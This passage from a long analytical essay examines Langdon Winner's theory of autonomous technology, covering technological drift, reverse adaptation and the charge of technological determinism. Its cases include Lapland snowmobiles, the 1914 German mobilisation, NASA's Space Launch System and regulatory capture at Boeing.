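The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology cheaply, but they do not yet know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, the technology has become part of the economy and of daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. It would affect even a minister with full legal authority and excellent advisers, whereas Winner's point is about who gets to take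 part in the decision. The two problems can make each other worse, since a minister who acts early has no organised public asking for action.

Linkage, Ellul's term for what Winner calls the "technological imperative", helps to explain why change becomes hard. People who adopt a technology must also supply "the entire set of means to the means", which for a car includes fuel, repair shops and roads. Drivers then move to places that only cars can reach, and shops follow them. A city that wanted fewer cars could have taxed them in the first year, but fifty years later it would also have to move houses.

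The claim that people cannot give up a technology can easily be exaggerated. An essay on the blog Cyborgology uses the phrase "de facto technological autonomy" for systems that people could give up in theory but not in practice, because the disruption would be unbearable. Its example is Japan, where campaigners hoped that the reactors shut down after the 2011 Fukushima disaster would stay shut, and a minister called the idea unrealistic. But Japan was able to bear the disruption of running without any nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015, importing more gas and coal to do so. It later restarted some of the reactors.

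Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could correct later at low cost, and keeping other options open in the meantime, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. This advice is sensible for a government comparing power stations, but it would have helped the herders less. Each herder could have gone back to a sled quite easily at first, but no one could restore a tame herd alone.

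### Knowledge in pieces

Winner also asks why anyone expects uncoordinated changes to turn out well. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had defended government by small adjustments, in which each group looks after its own concerns and bargains with the others. Nobody needs to understand the whole. The idea resembles Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which a merchant seeking only his own gain benefits society. Winner suggests there may be a second invisible hand that does harm. For example, a city can make one reasonable improvement after another and end up congested and hard to live in.

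Economists' partial answer is that self-interested trade often works out well because prices give traders information about what other people want, but it works badly when it harms people outside the trade. Each Skolt herder who left his reindeer unattended made the whole herd a little wilder, and none of them compensated the others. Some drift is therefore ordinary uncompensated harm, which a tax or a rule could in principle correct once someone noticed it. Lindblom himself said that some kinds of change are tolerable only if they come slowly, so his defence does not cover rapid change.

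Even an organisation with a single commander can fail to understand what it is doing. In the summer of 1966, analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses studied the American bombing of North Vietnam and found that it had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. Intelligence staff had carefully counted the bridges, roads and railway lines destroyed, but had not systematically studied how these counts related to the bombing's purpose, which was to weaken the enemy's ability and will to fight. The analysts themselves proposed a barrier of sensors and weapons. They expected the North Vietnamese to overcome it, so the Americans would have to keep improving it.

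Fragmented knowledge also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. A presidential panel that studied the Department of Defense in the late 1960s often could not find out where the department had made important decisions. When an American court martial tried Lieutenant William Calley for the massacre of civilians at My Lai, his defence argued that he was a mere cipher in a vast machine. His superiors said they could not have known what every unit was doing. Winner points out that closeness to the killing and distance from it had both become excuses, leaving everyone innocent "except the victims". He argues that large systems give everyone who works in them such excuses. He found a similar gap in responsibility in computing, where Marvin Minsky had argued that a programmer may not understand the limits of an evolving program, and so is not fully responsible for what it does.

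But people can use this excuse even when it is a bad one. Winner also discusses Adolf Eichmann, who organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps and called himself a small cog. The court in Jerusalem rejected this defence and convicted him. The Holocaust is also a poor example of drift, because Germany's leaders wanted and ordered it. My Lai is better evidence for Winner. The court martial convicted Calley in 1971, but no court convicted anyone above him.

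### August 1914

On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered general mobilisation, which set in motion the Schlieffen plan for fighting a war on two fronts by attacking France first. Winner takes the story from Barbara Tuchman's history *The Guns of August* (1962). One army corps needed 140 trains, made up of 6,010 railway cars, and another 140 trains for its supplies. At that rate, Germany's forty corps would have needed about 11,000 trains. The planners had scheduled the movement down to the number of axles that would cross a given bridge in a given time.

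Later that day the Kaiser heard from his ambassador in London that Britain might keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to call off the attack in the west and send the army east against Russia. Moltke said it could not be done. The arrangements had taken a year, he said, and an army sent east without them would be a disorganised mob with no supplies.

Winner mentions that Tuchman had evidence to the contrary but does not describe it. According to Tuchman, the General Staff had kept an alternative plan for war with Russia, in which all the trains ran east, and revised it every year until 1913. After the war General von Staab, who had headed the railway division, took Moltke's account as an insult to his department and wrote a book to refute it. He used charts and graphs to argue that if he had received the order on 1 August, he could have had four of the seven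 armies on the eastern front by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west.

Staab was defending his own reputation, and nobody ever tested his timetable. The report from London turned out to be a misunderstanding, and before midnight the Kaiser told Moltke to go ahead. If Staab was right, though, the railway system could have been redirected. The Kaiser had the authority to redirect it but did not know how, and he asked a man who said it was impossible. Winner rightly replies that Staab's evidence was no comfort to the Kaiser on the day. But the episode fits Seymour Melman's view that there is usually a person behind a supposedly runaway system, since the General Staff under Moltke had stopped updating the eastern plan the year before.

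### What scale and speed add

People complained about unforeseen results long before railways. Winner quotes the Athenian statesman Solon, who warned that nobody can tell how an action will end once it has begun. Machiavelli compared fortune to a river in flood. In the twentieth century, Hannah Arendt wrote that every action starts a chain reaction whose meaning becomes clear only when it is over. Winner accepts these points, which invite the objection that technological drift is just the unpredictability of all human action.

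Winner replies that people could have foreseen many of the results they call unintended. Nobody needed a theory of complex systems to predict that cities would get noisier. He calls such results "not not intended", meaning that no one aimed at them but no one planned to prevent them either. He thinks Western societies have in fact counted on technology to do more than they intended, because many of the surprises are good ones. Valdemar Poulsen, for example, could not have foreseen all the uses of his magnetic recorder. In what Winner describes as "a voluntary determinism", people accept the bad surprises for the sake of the good ones and call the whole process progress.

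This is a weaker claim than that technology governs its own course, because people who choose not to look ahead could choose otherwise. Their choice may be sensible, since a society that refused every invention until it knew all the effects would have very few inventions. Accepting surprises is a reasonable gamble when the bad ones are small and reversible, but a worse one as changes get faster and larger.

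Suppose a harm takes five years to become visible, and the people who suffer it need another three to organise. If a technology takes thirty years to spread at an even pace, about a quarter of its eventual users have adopted it after eight years, and most people can still decide with some knowledge of the results. If it takes four years to spread, as the snowmobile did in Kaldoaivi, everyone has adopted it before the harm is visible. The uncertainty Solon described is the same in both cases, but when a technology spreads faster, people have less time to learn about its results before they adopt it.

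The larger the scale of a change, the more people must act together to reverse it, and the fewer places remain where people can see what life is like without it. When only some districts have changed, the others can learn from their mistakes if they wait long enough. In early 1963 the Kaldoaivi herders demonstrated their snowmobiles at a roundup in Muddusjärvi, the next district. Their neighbours could see the advantages that day, years before the drawbacks appeared.

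### Assessing technologies and taking them apart

In a 1969 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, Harvey Brooks, Herbert Simon and others proposed to deal with drift through technology assessment, which means studying a technology's likely effects in advance and informing the public about them. They observed that no institution had the job of making the strongest possible case against a technological trend, and they wanted to bring more groups into the discussion. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995.

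Winner thought this was too weak. He compared it to putting "an alarm clock under the pillow" of the existing political system. The report repeatedly denied any wish to restrain technology, a denial he called a ritual oath. He also objected to the questions assessors asked, such as how much people would pay for clean rivers, or whether an airport's noise outweighed the convenience of having it in town. Such questions treat a technology as a cause with side effects, when in his view it becomes part of how people live. He thought using a technology at all mattered far more than how people regulated it. That is too strong, since speed limits and seat belts made French roads much safer without anyone giving up cars. But they did nothing to make French people less dependent on driving, which is the kind of effect Winner had in mind.

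Winner's alternative begins with the idea that technology "in a true sense is legislation". Like a law, a technology can determine what people must do and who may take part, but usually without a debate or a vote. If the Finnish parliament had made every reindeer herder buy a licence for $1,000, the herders would have argued about it for months. Instead, they came to need snowmobiles, which cost about as much, without anyone voting on the change. Winner compares modern societies to a constitutional convention whose delegates slept through the proceedings.

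If technologies are like laws, people can ask which ones suit the society they want. Winner suggests that ordinary people should be able to understand the systems that affect them and help design them. The systems should also be easy to alter, which is close to Collingridge's advice, and should not create much dependence. But Winner makes these suggestions half-heartedly, because existing technologies already occupy the space and use the resources, and nobody has a reliable method for building different ones.

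Winner therefore proposes a way of finding out, which he calls epistemological Luddism. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines, and he credits them with asking whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work. Instead of smashing machines, a group would agree in advance to do without some technology for a time, such as the car, the telephone or television. Its members would carefully record what they miss and which habits depend on the technology, then decide whether to go back to it and on what terms. Winner also suggests that societies might sometimes refuse to repair a failing system and see what people put in its place. Refusing to repair a water supply would be reckless, and he rules out anything that would endanger life or safety.

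In a 2020 interview with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, he described the method as a matter of "tiny, modest steps", lasting perhaps a week or a month. Nordmann quotes him on a version from his university classes, in which students went one week without a technology they relied on and wrote down what happened. The exercise can show students how much they depend on a device, but it is less good at showing life without it, because a student who gives up the telephone for a week still has friends who arrange everything by telephone. Similarly, a herder who parked his snowmobile for a week in 1970 would have learned only that he could not catch wild reindeer on skis.

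A better test needs enough people to take part at once. In 2006 Stockholm charged drivers for entering the city centre for seven months and then stopped. The trial was milder than what Winner proposed, because it restricted cars without removing them, but it covered a whole city. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Many residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but in a referendum that September, after living with and without it, a narrow majority voted to bring it back.

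## Reverse adaptation: when ends are changed to fit the means

The Lapland herders' aims changed little after the snowmobile arrived. They still wanted to find their reindeer and make a living from them, and many could see that the machine had made this harder. Winner thought technology could also change what people want. He called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". This reverses the tool-use picture, because a householder who already owns a pump comes to want whatever a pump can do.

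Winner uses the term at two levels. Individuals can adopt the standards of their machines and methods as their own, and the people who run large technical systems can change the goals that the rest of society sets for those systems. The second claim is the political one, and it has better evidence.

### How individuals' aims change

Efficiency, speed and precise measurement are sensible standards in a factory. Winner argues that people who work under them all day start applying them elsewhere. His example is Evelyn Wood's speed-reading course, "reading dynamics", which judged reading by words per minute and comprehension. A reader who followed Nietzsche's advice to take a walk and think over what they found in a book would have scored poorly by these measures.

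Winner describes two ways that ends are changed to fit the means. One is psychological. Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young Americans, wrote of a "technological ego" that puts problem-solving and self-control first and seldom gives way to play or feeling. The other is that institutions arrange decisions so that only arguments about means have any effect, as when a motorway inquiry ignores residents' love of a valley. The second explanation is stronger because it doesn't depend on people's personalities.

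Winner says the psychological change is not inevitable, but he finds it hard to see how people could avoid it in the long run. It isn't that hard to see, since plenty of people with hurried jobs take up gardening or knitting partly because these are slow, and someone can skim a report on Friday and linger over a novel on Saturday. To support his claim, Winner would need a study that followed the same people for years and found them applying the standards of work to more and more of their lives, and he offers none.

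He also argues that people's general ends narrow into wants for particular devices. The desire to move about becomes the desire to own a car, and the need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service. Linkage then commits people to the network behind each device. Winner says that whenever he switches on his electric typewriter, he votes for everything that Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, has connected.

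This narrowing does harm when the device performs better but the original end suffers. Suppose a town widens its main road, and traffic speeds up from 30 to 45 kilometres an hour. Because patients can now drive farther, the health authority replaces a clinic two kilometres away with a larger one six kilometres away. The drive now takes eight minutes instead of four. The wider road has made things worse by the residents' original standard, which was how soon they could see a doctor, but they will call it a success if they have come to think of mobility as fast driving.

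Measurement can change ends too. In the 1970s American high-school students spent much of their final year practising for the College Board's multiple-choice tests. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests did not require it. The College Board added an essay to the SAT in 2005. Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the Board's published sample essays and found that longer ones nearly always got higher marks, even when they contained factual errors. So teachers who wanted good results had a reason to teach students to write at length. The Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021.

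### When a goal becomes a risk

Winner's argument starts from the dependence of large technical systems on things outside them. A power company needs fuel, customers and permission to run its lines, and losing any of these could shut it down. Its managers therefore try to make outside conditions predictable, for instance by buying a coal mine or signing a twenty-year contract. But customers may also stop wanting so much electricity, or a legislature may decide that the company should serve some other purpose. The managers have the same reason to control these uncertainties as any others. Winner says the system then treats its ends as one more "input".

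He usually writes that "the system" decides, seeks or discovers something. He explains that he means the whole arrangement of people and equipment, "with human beings fully present, acting, and thinking". His five patterns are all things that managers, engineers and officials do, and he says they are common but not universal.

### Controlling markets

Winner relies on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith for the first pattern. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), Galbraith argued that large firms had replaced much of the market with planning. A new car takes years to develop and needs expensive machinery that is useless for anything else, so the maker cannot leave its supplies and sales to chance. Galbraith said a firm could instead buy its suppliers or sales outlets, grow big enough to dictate prices to smaller firms, or fix prices and quantities in long contracts. He thought ideology had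 little to do with this, and attributed the shape of economic society to "the imperatives of technology and organization" (quoted in The New York Review of Books' review of the book).

Winner treats all this as settled and calls it part of "modern folklore", but economists disputed it. According to *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* (Skidelsky, 1996), critics said that Galbraith had exaggerated the power of the largest companies and played down the independence of consumers and governments. Milton Friedman argued that Galbraith's hypotheses failed when tested. Later events favour the critics. Among the companies Galbraith used as examples, General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, General Electric finished splitting into three companies in 2024, and Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025. But the American government also put about $50 billion into rescuing General Motors, as Winner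 would have expected for a system on which so many jobs depended.

Google provides a recent example of control by contract. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers. Users could switch to another search engine in a few seconds, but most never did. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had used these agreements to maintain an illegal monopoly.

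### Controlling regulators

Voters and legislators are supposed to set limits on large systems from outside. Winner observes that railways, oil companies and public utilities have often controlled the agencies that regulate them, and that nobody is surprised when Standard Oil spends millions fighting a law against pollution. He thinks the best examples are public bodies, especially the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways and could largely write its own instructions.

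The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented later case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf, partly because it had too few specialists to check everything itself. Boeing lobbied for a law that gave manufacturers a larger role in certifying their own aircraft, and Congress passed it in October 2018. Later that month a 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two accidents killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Boeing's influence had limits, since Congress passed a law strengthening the FAA's supervision in December 2020, but it did so only after both crashes.

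### Finding a new mission

In the third pattern, an organisation achieves its original goal and its managers look for another one that will use the same staff and equipment. Winner's example is NASA after the Moon landings, when its proposals included a space shuttle, missions to Mars and Venus, and short-range aircraft. Whatever the project, he says, its supporters argued that the country should not break up the aerospace "team". He hypothesises more generally that if society thinks a system is important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, society will support that purpose whether or not it has any value.

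His own examples count against such a strong claim. He lists an anti-missile system and a supersonic airliner among the projects that firms and agencies promoted in this way. Congress stopped paying for the airliner in 1971, and the army shut down its only anti-missile site in 1976, within months of completing it. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975.

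The hypothesis fits NASA's next large rocket much better. In 2010 Congress ordered the agency to build the Space Launch System, and to use the space shuttle's contracts, workforce and factories where practicable. At the time President Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid. NASA later planned to bring a piece of an asteroid to the astronauts, and in 2017 the Trump administration dropped that plan and chose the Moon instead. NASA kept building the rocket through each change of destination, and it first flew in 2022. That year NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four missions would cost $4.1 billion to launch.

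### Creating needs and finding crises

Winner's fourth pattern is that companies, besides influencing markets and politicians, also create the needs they serve. As The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic* explains, Galbraith contrasted an "accepted sequence", in which consumers want something and firms respond, with a "revised sequence", in which firms decide what to make and then persuade people to want it. Winner's examples are automatic garage-door openers and extra-dry deodorant. He accepts that people really have these needs and does not call them false. He objects that they are not autonomous, since they exist largely because a manufacturer required customers to have them.

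Galbraith had drawn a stronger conclusion in an earlier book, which Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants". Friedrich Hayek conceded that most wants come from other people but denied that this made them unimportant. Nobody is born wanting novels or string quartets either. Winner partly accepts this, but replies that companies now stimulate wants far more deliberately than anyone did in the past. This is true, but their efforts often fail. Coca-Cola tested a new recipe on nearly 200,000 people before launching it in 1985, and brought back the old one within three months.

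The painkiller OxyContin is a much more serious case. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996 and told doctors it was less addictive than other opioids. Sales rose from $48 million that year to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. Many patients took it for pain they already had, but those who became addicted then needed it because they had taken it. In 2007 an affiliated company and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug.

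The fifth pattern is to find a threat or shortage that only a larger system can deal with. Winner says managers need not lie to do this, because they have most of the information about their own operations and can choose which parts to publish. Outsiders can see a shortage but may not know enough to ask what else could be done about it. Winner's main example is the Department of Defense, which could usually produce intelligence of a "gap" between American and Soviet weapons when Congress lost interest in new ones. In 1970, The New York Review of Books had made the same complaint about missile and bomber gaps.

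A few years later, officials and outside experts began to warn of a "window of vulnerability", a period when Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. The Air Force wanted a new missile, the MX, and proposed to move it between thousands of shelters so that Soviet planners would not know where to aim. Residents and politicians objected to the plan, and in 1983 a presidential commission recommended putting 100 of the missiles in existing silos, although the vulnerability of those silos had been the main argument for the new missile. The commission reasoned that American submarines and bombers would deter an attack anyway. Congress eventually paid for 50 of the missiles.

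Winner notes that people sometimes combine the patterns. Power companies in the 1970s spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis, so they helped create both the need and the shortage. He calls such cases "double reverse adaptations". He also expects managers to combine control of markets with control of regulators, or to use political influence to obtain a new mission.

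But utilities that warned of shortages often believed their own warnings. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in ten years, and many companies planned as if this would continue. After 1973 growth fell to less than half that rate. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of utilities in the north-west, started building five nuclear reactors to meet the expected demand. It finished one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Its managers had plenty of influence and could cite an official crisis, but they could not make people use as much electricity as they had planned for.

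### Goal displacement, Goodhart's law and capture

Reverse adaptation resembles three better-known ways in which goals go wrong. One is goal displacement, in which officials come to treat a rule as an end in itself. Robert Merton, who later wrote the foreword to Ellul's book, described it in a 1940 essay. In his example, officials refused US citizenship to Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot, because he had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the country by flying with Admiral Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica. A railway guard does the same when he sends off the last train exactly on time while passengers from a late connection are running towards it.

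In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. This became known as Goodhart's law, and its popular form is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, if a minister orders the railway to be more punctual, its managers can add ten minutes to every journey in the timetable. More trains will then arrive on time, even though passengers will get home later.

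Regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler analysed in 1971, occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. The railway company might, for example, persuade the regulator to count a train as punctual if it is less than ten minutes late.

In each of these cases, passengers still want to get home quickly and can complain that the railway is failing them. Reverse adaptation has occurred when passengers and ministers believe a good railway is one that keeps to its timetable, and nobody thinks to complain about slow trains. Goal displacement, gaming a measure and capture can all contribute to this. Merton came close to the idea in his foreword to Ellul, where he wrote that technique turns means into ends.

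By this standard, several of Winner's cases are more ordinary than reverse adaptation. His second pattern is mostly regulatory capture, and the public never came to want unsafe aircraft or polluted air. The Space Launch System is a better example, because Congress made preserving a workforce one of its own goals.

### Are people captives only of other people?

Seymour Melman, the Columbia University professor of industrial engineering who insisted that people are captives only of other people, attributes the growth of the military economy to managers. In *How the Military Economy Works*, Melman (1974) says that managers of all kinds have a professional drive to extend their power to make decisions. He reports that the Pentagon timed its contracts so that a large firm received new work as its old project was ending. In 1964 Senator George McGovern and thirty other senators proposed a commission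 to plan for converting military industry to civilian work. According to Melman, the White House and senior Pentagon officers killed the bill. If he is right, particular people chose not to prepare for a smaller military economy.

He has a similar explanation for the F-111 warplane. *Pentagon Capitalism*, an anonymous 2025 essay on Melman's book of that name, recounts that the Pentagon gave the contract to General Dynamics although Boeing had made a better bid. General Dynamics was deep in debt, and Melman thought the Pentagon wanted to keep it available as a contractor. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said the reason was that the General Dynamics design let the Air Force and the Navy share more parts.

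All five patterns fit Melman's account easily. Managers who control their markets, influence their regulators and find new missions keep their jobs and gain power, so we don't need a theory of autonomous technology to explain why they would want to do these things. Winner says at the start of his book that criticisms like Melman's make "a great deal of sense", and admits that his own approach is one-sided. He later replies that "no matter who is in a position of control", they will have to take roughly the same steps to maintain and expand the technology. For example, a socialist energy minister and a conservative one both have to maintain the electricity supply.

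Melman is closer to this than his slogan suggests. The 1970 review in The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that "the crucial factor is the institution's nature", whoever its chiefs are. *Pentagon Capitalism* quotes his view that the controlling factor was "not a personality, not a conspiracy" but the normal operation of the Pentagon's management. *The American Corporate-State Regime*, a chapter from his last book, says that the new management strengthened authoritarian habits regardless of what the Kennedy White House intended. In 1991, *Military State Capitalism* described a form of military economy that had spread across the world regardless of ideology, history or culture.

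Both men therefore expect that replacing the managers would change little. If Melman is right, however, new rules about how managers gain power and promotion should alter what they do, even if the equipment stays the same, whereas on Winner's view such rules should make little difference as long as society depends on the equipment.

Winner's main evidence is the Russian Revolution, which replaced the owners of a whole economy. In 1917 Lenin expected armed workers to take control of production within a day. He thought capitalism had simplified administration so much that anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic could take part. But he also wanted electrification and the American engineer Frederick Taylor's methods of timing and directing workers' every movement. The Soviet Union did industrialize, but workers' control disappeared. Winner thinks the requirements of the technology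 were one important reason, though he says it would be absurd to ignore the wars, the economic crises and the personalities of the leaders and treat technology as the only one.

The Soviet case does not distinguish between the two explanations, because the revolution replaced one hierarchy of managers with another. Yugoslavia comes closer to a test, because from 1950 its factories had elected workers' councils with legal authority over management. The sociologist Josip Obradović studied council meetings and found that managers and technical specialists dominated them. This supports Winner, since the people who understood the machinery still had most of the influence even though the formal rules had changed.

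The closure of American military bases is evidence to the contrary. Congress blocked almost every major closure for about a decade because members wanted to protect jobs in their districts. In 1988 it set up an independent commission whose list of closures would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Five rounds of this procedure, the last in 2005, closed more than 350 installations. The Defense Department wanted the closures, so the case is better evidence about legislators than about Melman's managers, but it shows that a change in the rules can overcome an interest in keeping a system going.

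The Space Launch System shows why merely replacing people is a poor test. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, where NASA manages the rocket, protected it for years and retired in January 2023. In 2025 the White House proposed ending the programme after its third flight, and Congress funded the fourth and fifth missions anyway. Shelby's departure had made little difference, as Winner would predict. But the remaining senators also had constituents with space industry jobs, so they had the same reasons as Shelby to support the rocket.

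Organisations with hardly any technology can behave in the same way. The American charity now called the March of Dimes raised money to fight polio, and the Salk vaccine of 1955 largely achieved its purpose. In 1958 it took up birth defects, which kept its staff and volunteers at work. Technology matters more to how much pressure managers can apply than to whether they find a new mission. A country cannot let its only electricity supplier close the way it could let a charity close, and the supplier's managers can use that fact when they ask for money or permission. Melman better explains why managers want their organisations to grow, while Winner better explains why other people find it so hard to refuse them. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) similarly presents Winner's theory as a complement to social explanations of technology.

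### A test that Winner did not perform

Winner suggested comparing his theory with the ordinary account of tools by working out how much of the federal budget, or of a consumer's yearly spending, goes to ends that people chose independently, and how much goes to the requirements of existing systems. He wrote that it was "not my present purpose to perform such tests".

A payment can be hard to classify because it may serve both a human end and the technical system meant to achieve it. A household pays its electricity bill to get light, but the payment also helps maintain the grid. A new bomber may counter a real threat and also keep its manufacturer in business. Asking officials for their reasons would not help much, because they would describe almost everything as serving a public purpose.

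A more practical method would be to look at programmes whose purpose or equipment has changed. If people replace the equipment but keep the purpose, the ends probably determine the means. If they keep the equipment but replace the purpose, as happened with the Space Launch System, reverse adaptation is more likely. The campaign against smallpox belongs in the first group. After the last natural case, in Somalia in October 1977, health authorities stopped routine vaccination, although a worldwide organisation existed to provide it. Counting both kinds of change across a whole budget would show how common each is, which a collection of striking examples cannot do.

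### Does everything end in a centralised state?

Winner disagrees with Ellul about where this leads. Ellul thought that technical systems would keep joining together until the state coordinated them all. His example was electricity. Separate networks are expensive and awkward to run, so engineers demand that they be connected. Transport, industry and communications then need to fit together as well, and only the state can plan the whole, so in practice its experts end up governing.

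Winner separates three claims about centralisation that people often conflate: that a few large organisations may come to dominate an industry, that each may be run from its centre, and that the state may take control of them all. He largely accepts the first two, although he mentions research showing that branches often use their local knowledge to resist head office. He rejects the third because managers who have gained control over their markets and regulators have the means and the motive to stop anyone from controlling them. Resistance should therefore be greatest just before complete integration. In his view, the large systems mostly place demands on the state, rather than the reverse.

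This also changes what he means by technocracy, which does not depend on rule by experts. Any senator or voter can see that a region needs electricity and that people would lose their jobs if a factory closed, and can reach the conclusion that the existing system requires.

The Texas electricity grid fits Winner's account better than Ellul's. Texan utilities had long avoided sending power to other states because that would bring them under federal regulation. In May 1976 one company deliberately sent some to Oklahoma, and others cut their connections to it within hours. Engineers could have joined the grids, but the companies refused in order to stay independent. Texas still has only small links to its neighbours. When a winter storm shut down many of its power stations in February 2021, it could import little electricity, and millions of people lost power.

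The Soviet Union seems to fit Ellul's prediction, since the state owned and planned nearly everything, but its industrial ministries still made many of their own parts and building materials because they did not trust other ministries to deliver them. They were using Galbraith's first method of escaping the market to reduce their dependence on a plan.

The history of the American telephone network is hard to reconcile with Winner's view. AT&T ran almost all of the network, and had as much expertise, money and political influence as any organisation in the country. The Justice Department sued the company under antitrust law, and in 1984 AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies. The state had imposed its decision on one of the largest technical systems in the world, dividing it instead of absorbing it.

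## The charge of technological determinism

Critics have most often dismissed Ellul and Winner by calling them technological determinists. Technological determinism is a family of views that stress the autonomy of technical change and its power to shape society, and hardly anybody professes it. *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong*, an essay in the journal *Representations*, lists the term among academic insults that accuse people of faults they don't know they have. According to Shaw Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, Winner observed in 2001 that scholars were working hard to discredit determinism and that talk of inevitability had become unfashionable in academia.

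The label covers at least three claims:

- Technology develops by a logic of its own, whatever people want from it.
- The technology a society has fixes the form of that society.
- No human will could alter either of these things.

People can hold one of these claims without the others. Several inventors were close to radio in the 1890s, so it would probably have arrived without Guglielmo Marconi. In the 1920s the United States left broadcasting mainly to commercial stations, while Britain gave it to a public corporation. Someone who thinks radio was bound to come, but that each country could decide how to use it, accepts only the first claim. A planner who says motorways always produce suburbs, but that a town can refuse a motorway, accepts only the second.

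The third claim is stronger than the autonomous technology thesis requires. The thesis requires only that no one sets technology's course, as with the five towns' bus timetable, not that no one could set it.

In *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx distinguished hard determinism, which attributes the power to bring about change to technology itself, from soft determinism, which attributes it to the surrounding economy, politics and culture. Ellul is near the hard end when he writes that technology "maps its own route", though less so when he explains that this is shorthand for what technicians do. Winner is a soft determinist at most. He points out that every technology determines something, since a machine that gave no definite form to any activity would be useless. But he thinks nobody can prove that technology is the main cause of social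 change, because nobody can isolate it from climate, religion, markets and other influences. He was also impatient with scholars who make this objection and then drop the subject.

### Bimber's three accounts

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in "Three Faces of Technological Determinism" (1994), sorted these theories into three kinds according to what drives the process in each. In normative accounts, people come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity, and so give up the ethical and political standards they could use to object to a technology. In law-like accounts, which Bimber called nomological, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, which technology brings about whatever people want. In accounts based on unintended consequences, people act freely but cannot foresee or control the results of their technologies.

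Bimber thought that only the law-like accounts should be called technological determinism. A normative account depends on attitudes that people could change, and legislation and wars, like machines, have unintended consequences.

By these definitions, Ellul's account is mainly normative, since it rests on people's habit of keeping whichever method is most efficient. His two laws of self-augmentation, that technical progress is irreversible and that it is geometric, are closer to law-like determinism. Winner's technological drift fits the unintended-consequences kind, while his reverse adaptation is normative because it concerns people who adopt the standards of the means they use. Refuting law-like determinism would therefore refute Ellul's boldest claims but almost nothing in Winner.

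### Heilbroner and the steam-mill

*Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) came closer to a law-like account. It begins with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner then asked whether inventions have to come in a fixed order, and whether each stage of technology brings a particular kind of society.

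Heilbroner believed that production technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", at least in societies that want to develop it. He offered three pieces of evidence but admitted that they didn't prove it. First, different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Second, inventors advance in small steps. For example, nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, scientists can say roughly what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years.

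Heilbroner explained the sequence by two limits. People cannot apply knowledge they do not have, and they cannot make things that are beyond the ability of their workshops. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder. To produce steam engines in quantity, a country also needed a machine-tool industry and enough capital to support such specialised trades.

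These limits are real, but the claim about prediction was too optimistic. In the year Heilbroner's article appeared, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked experts to judge the list. He reported in 2002 that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications had been correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields.

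Heilbroner was more cautious on his second question. A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive when the machines start, and managers to coordinate them. But the Soviet Union had similar factories and no capitalists, so he suggested that Marx should have written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He also noted that societies influence which inventions succeed. Manufacturers in France and then England introduced interchangeable parts, but the method became established in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He recommended "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James, who had used it scornfully for philosophers who say that everything is determined and that people are free anyway.

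In the passage that Winner took up, Heilbroner confined the problem to the period of "high capitalism and low socialism". He thought no earlier institution had systematically directed invention towards production as the market did. Markets also determined which inventions spread, and laissez-faire doctrine discouraged governments from softening the effects. People therefore experienced technical change as an impersonal force, although it consisted of their own purchases and investments. He expected this to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967.

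Heilbroner's theory explains change without a controller and needs no law of history, and it is more useful to Winner than to a hard determinist. He was wrong, though, to think that society's surrender to the market was already waning. Within twenty years, the American government had deregulated its airlines and the British government had sold its telephone company. By his own reasoning, the epoch he described has lasted longer than he expected.

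### "Technology" as the subject of a verb

Leo Marx, an American cultural historian, thought the word "technology" misled people. Winner had noticed how widely its meaning had spread, and Marx (2010), in *Technology*, found that Americans did not commonly use it for machines and methods themselves until the 1930s. By then, older words such as "machine" no longer fitted. A locomotive was a machine, but a railway was also a company with track, capital and employees, and people needed one name for all of it. The name they adopted was so general that they began to speak of technology as a single thing that acts.

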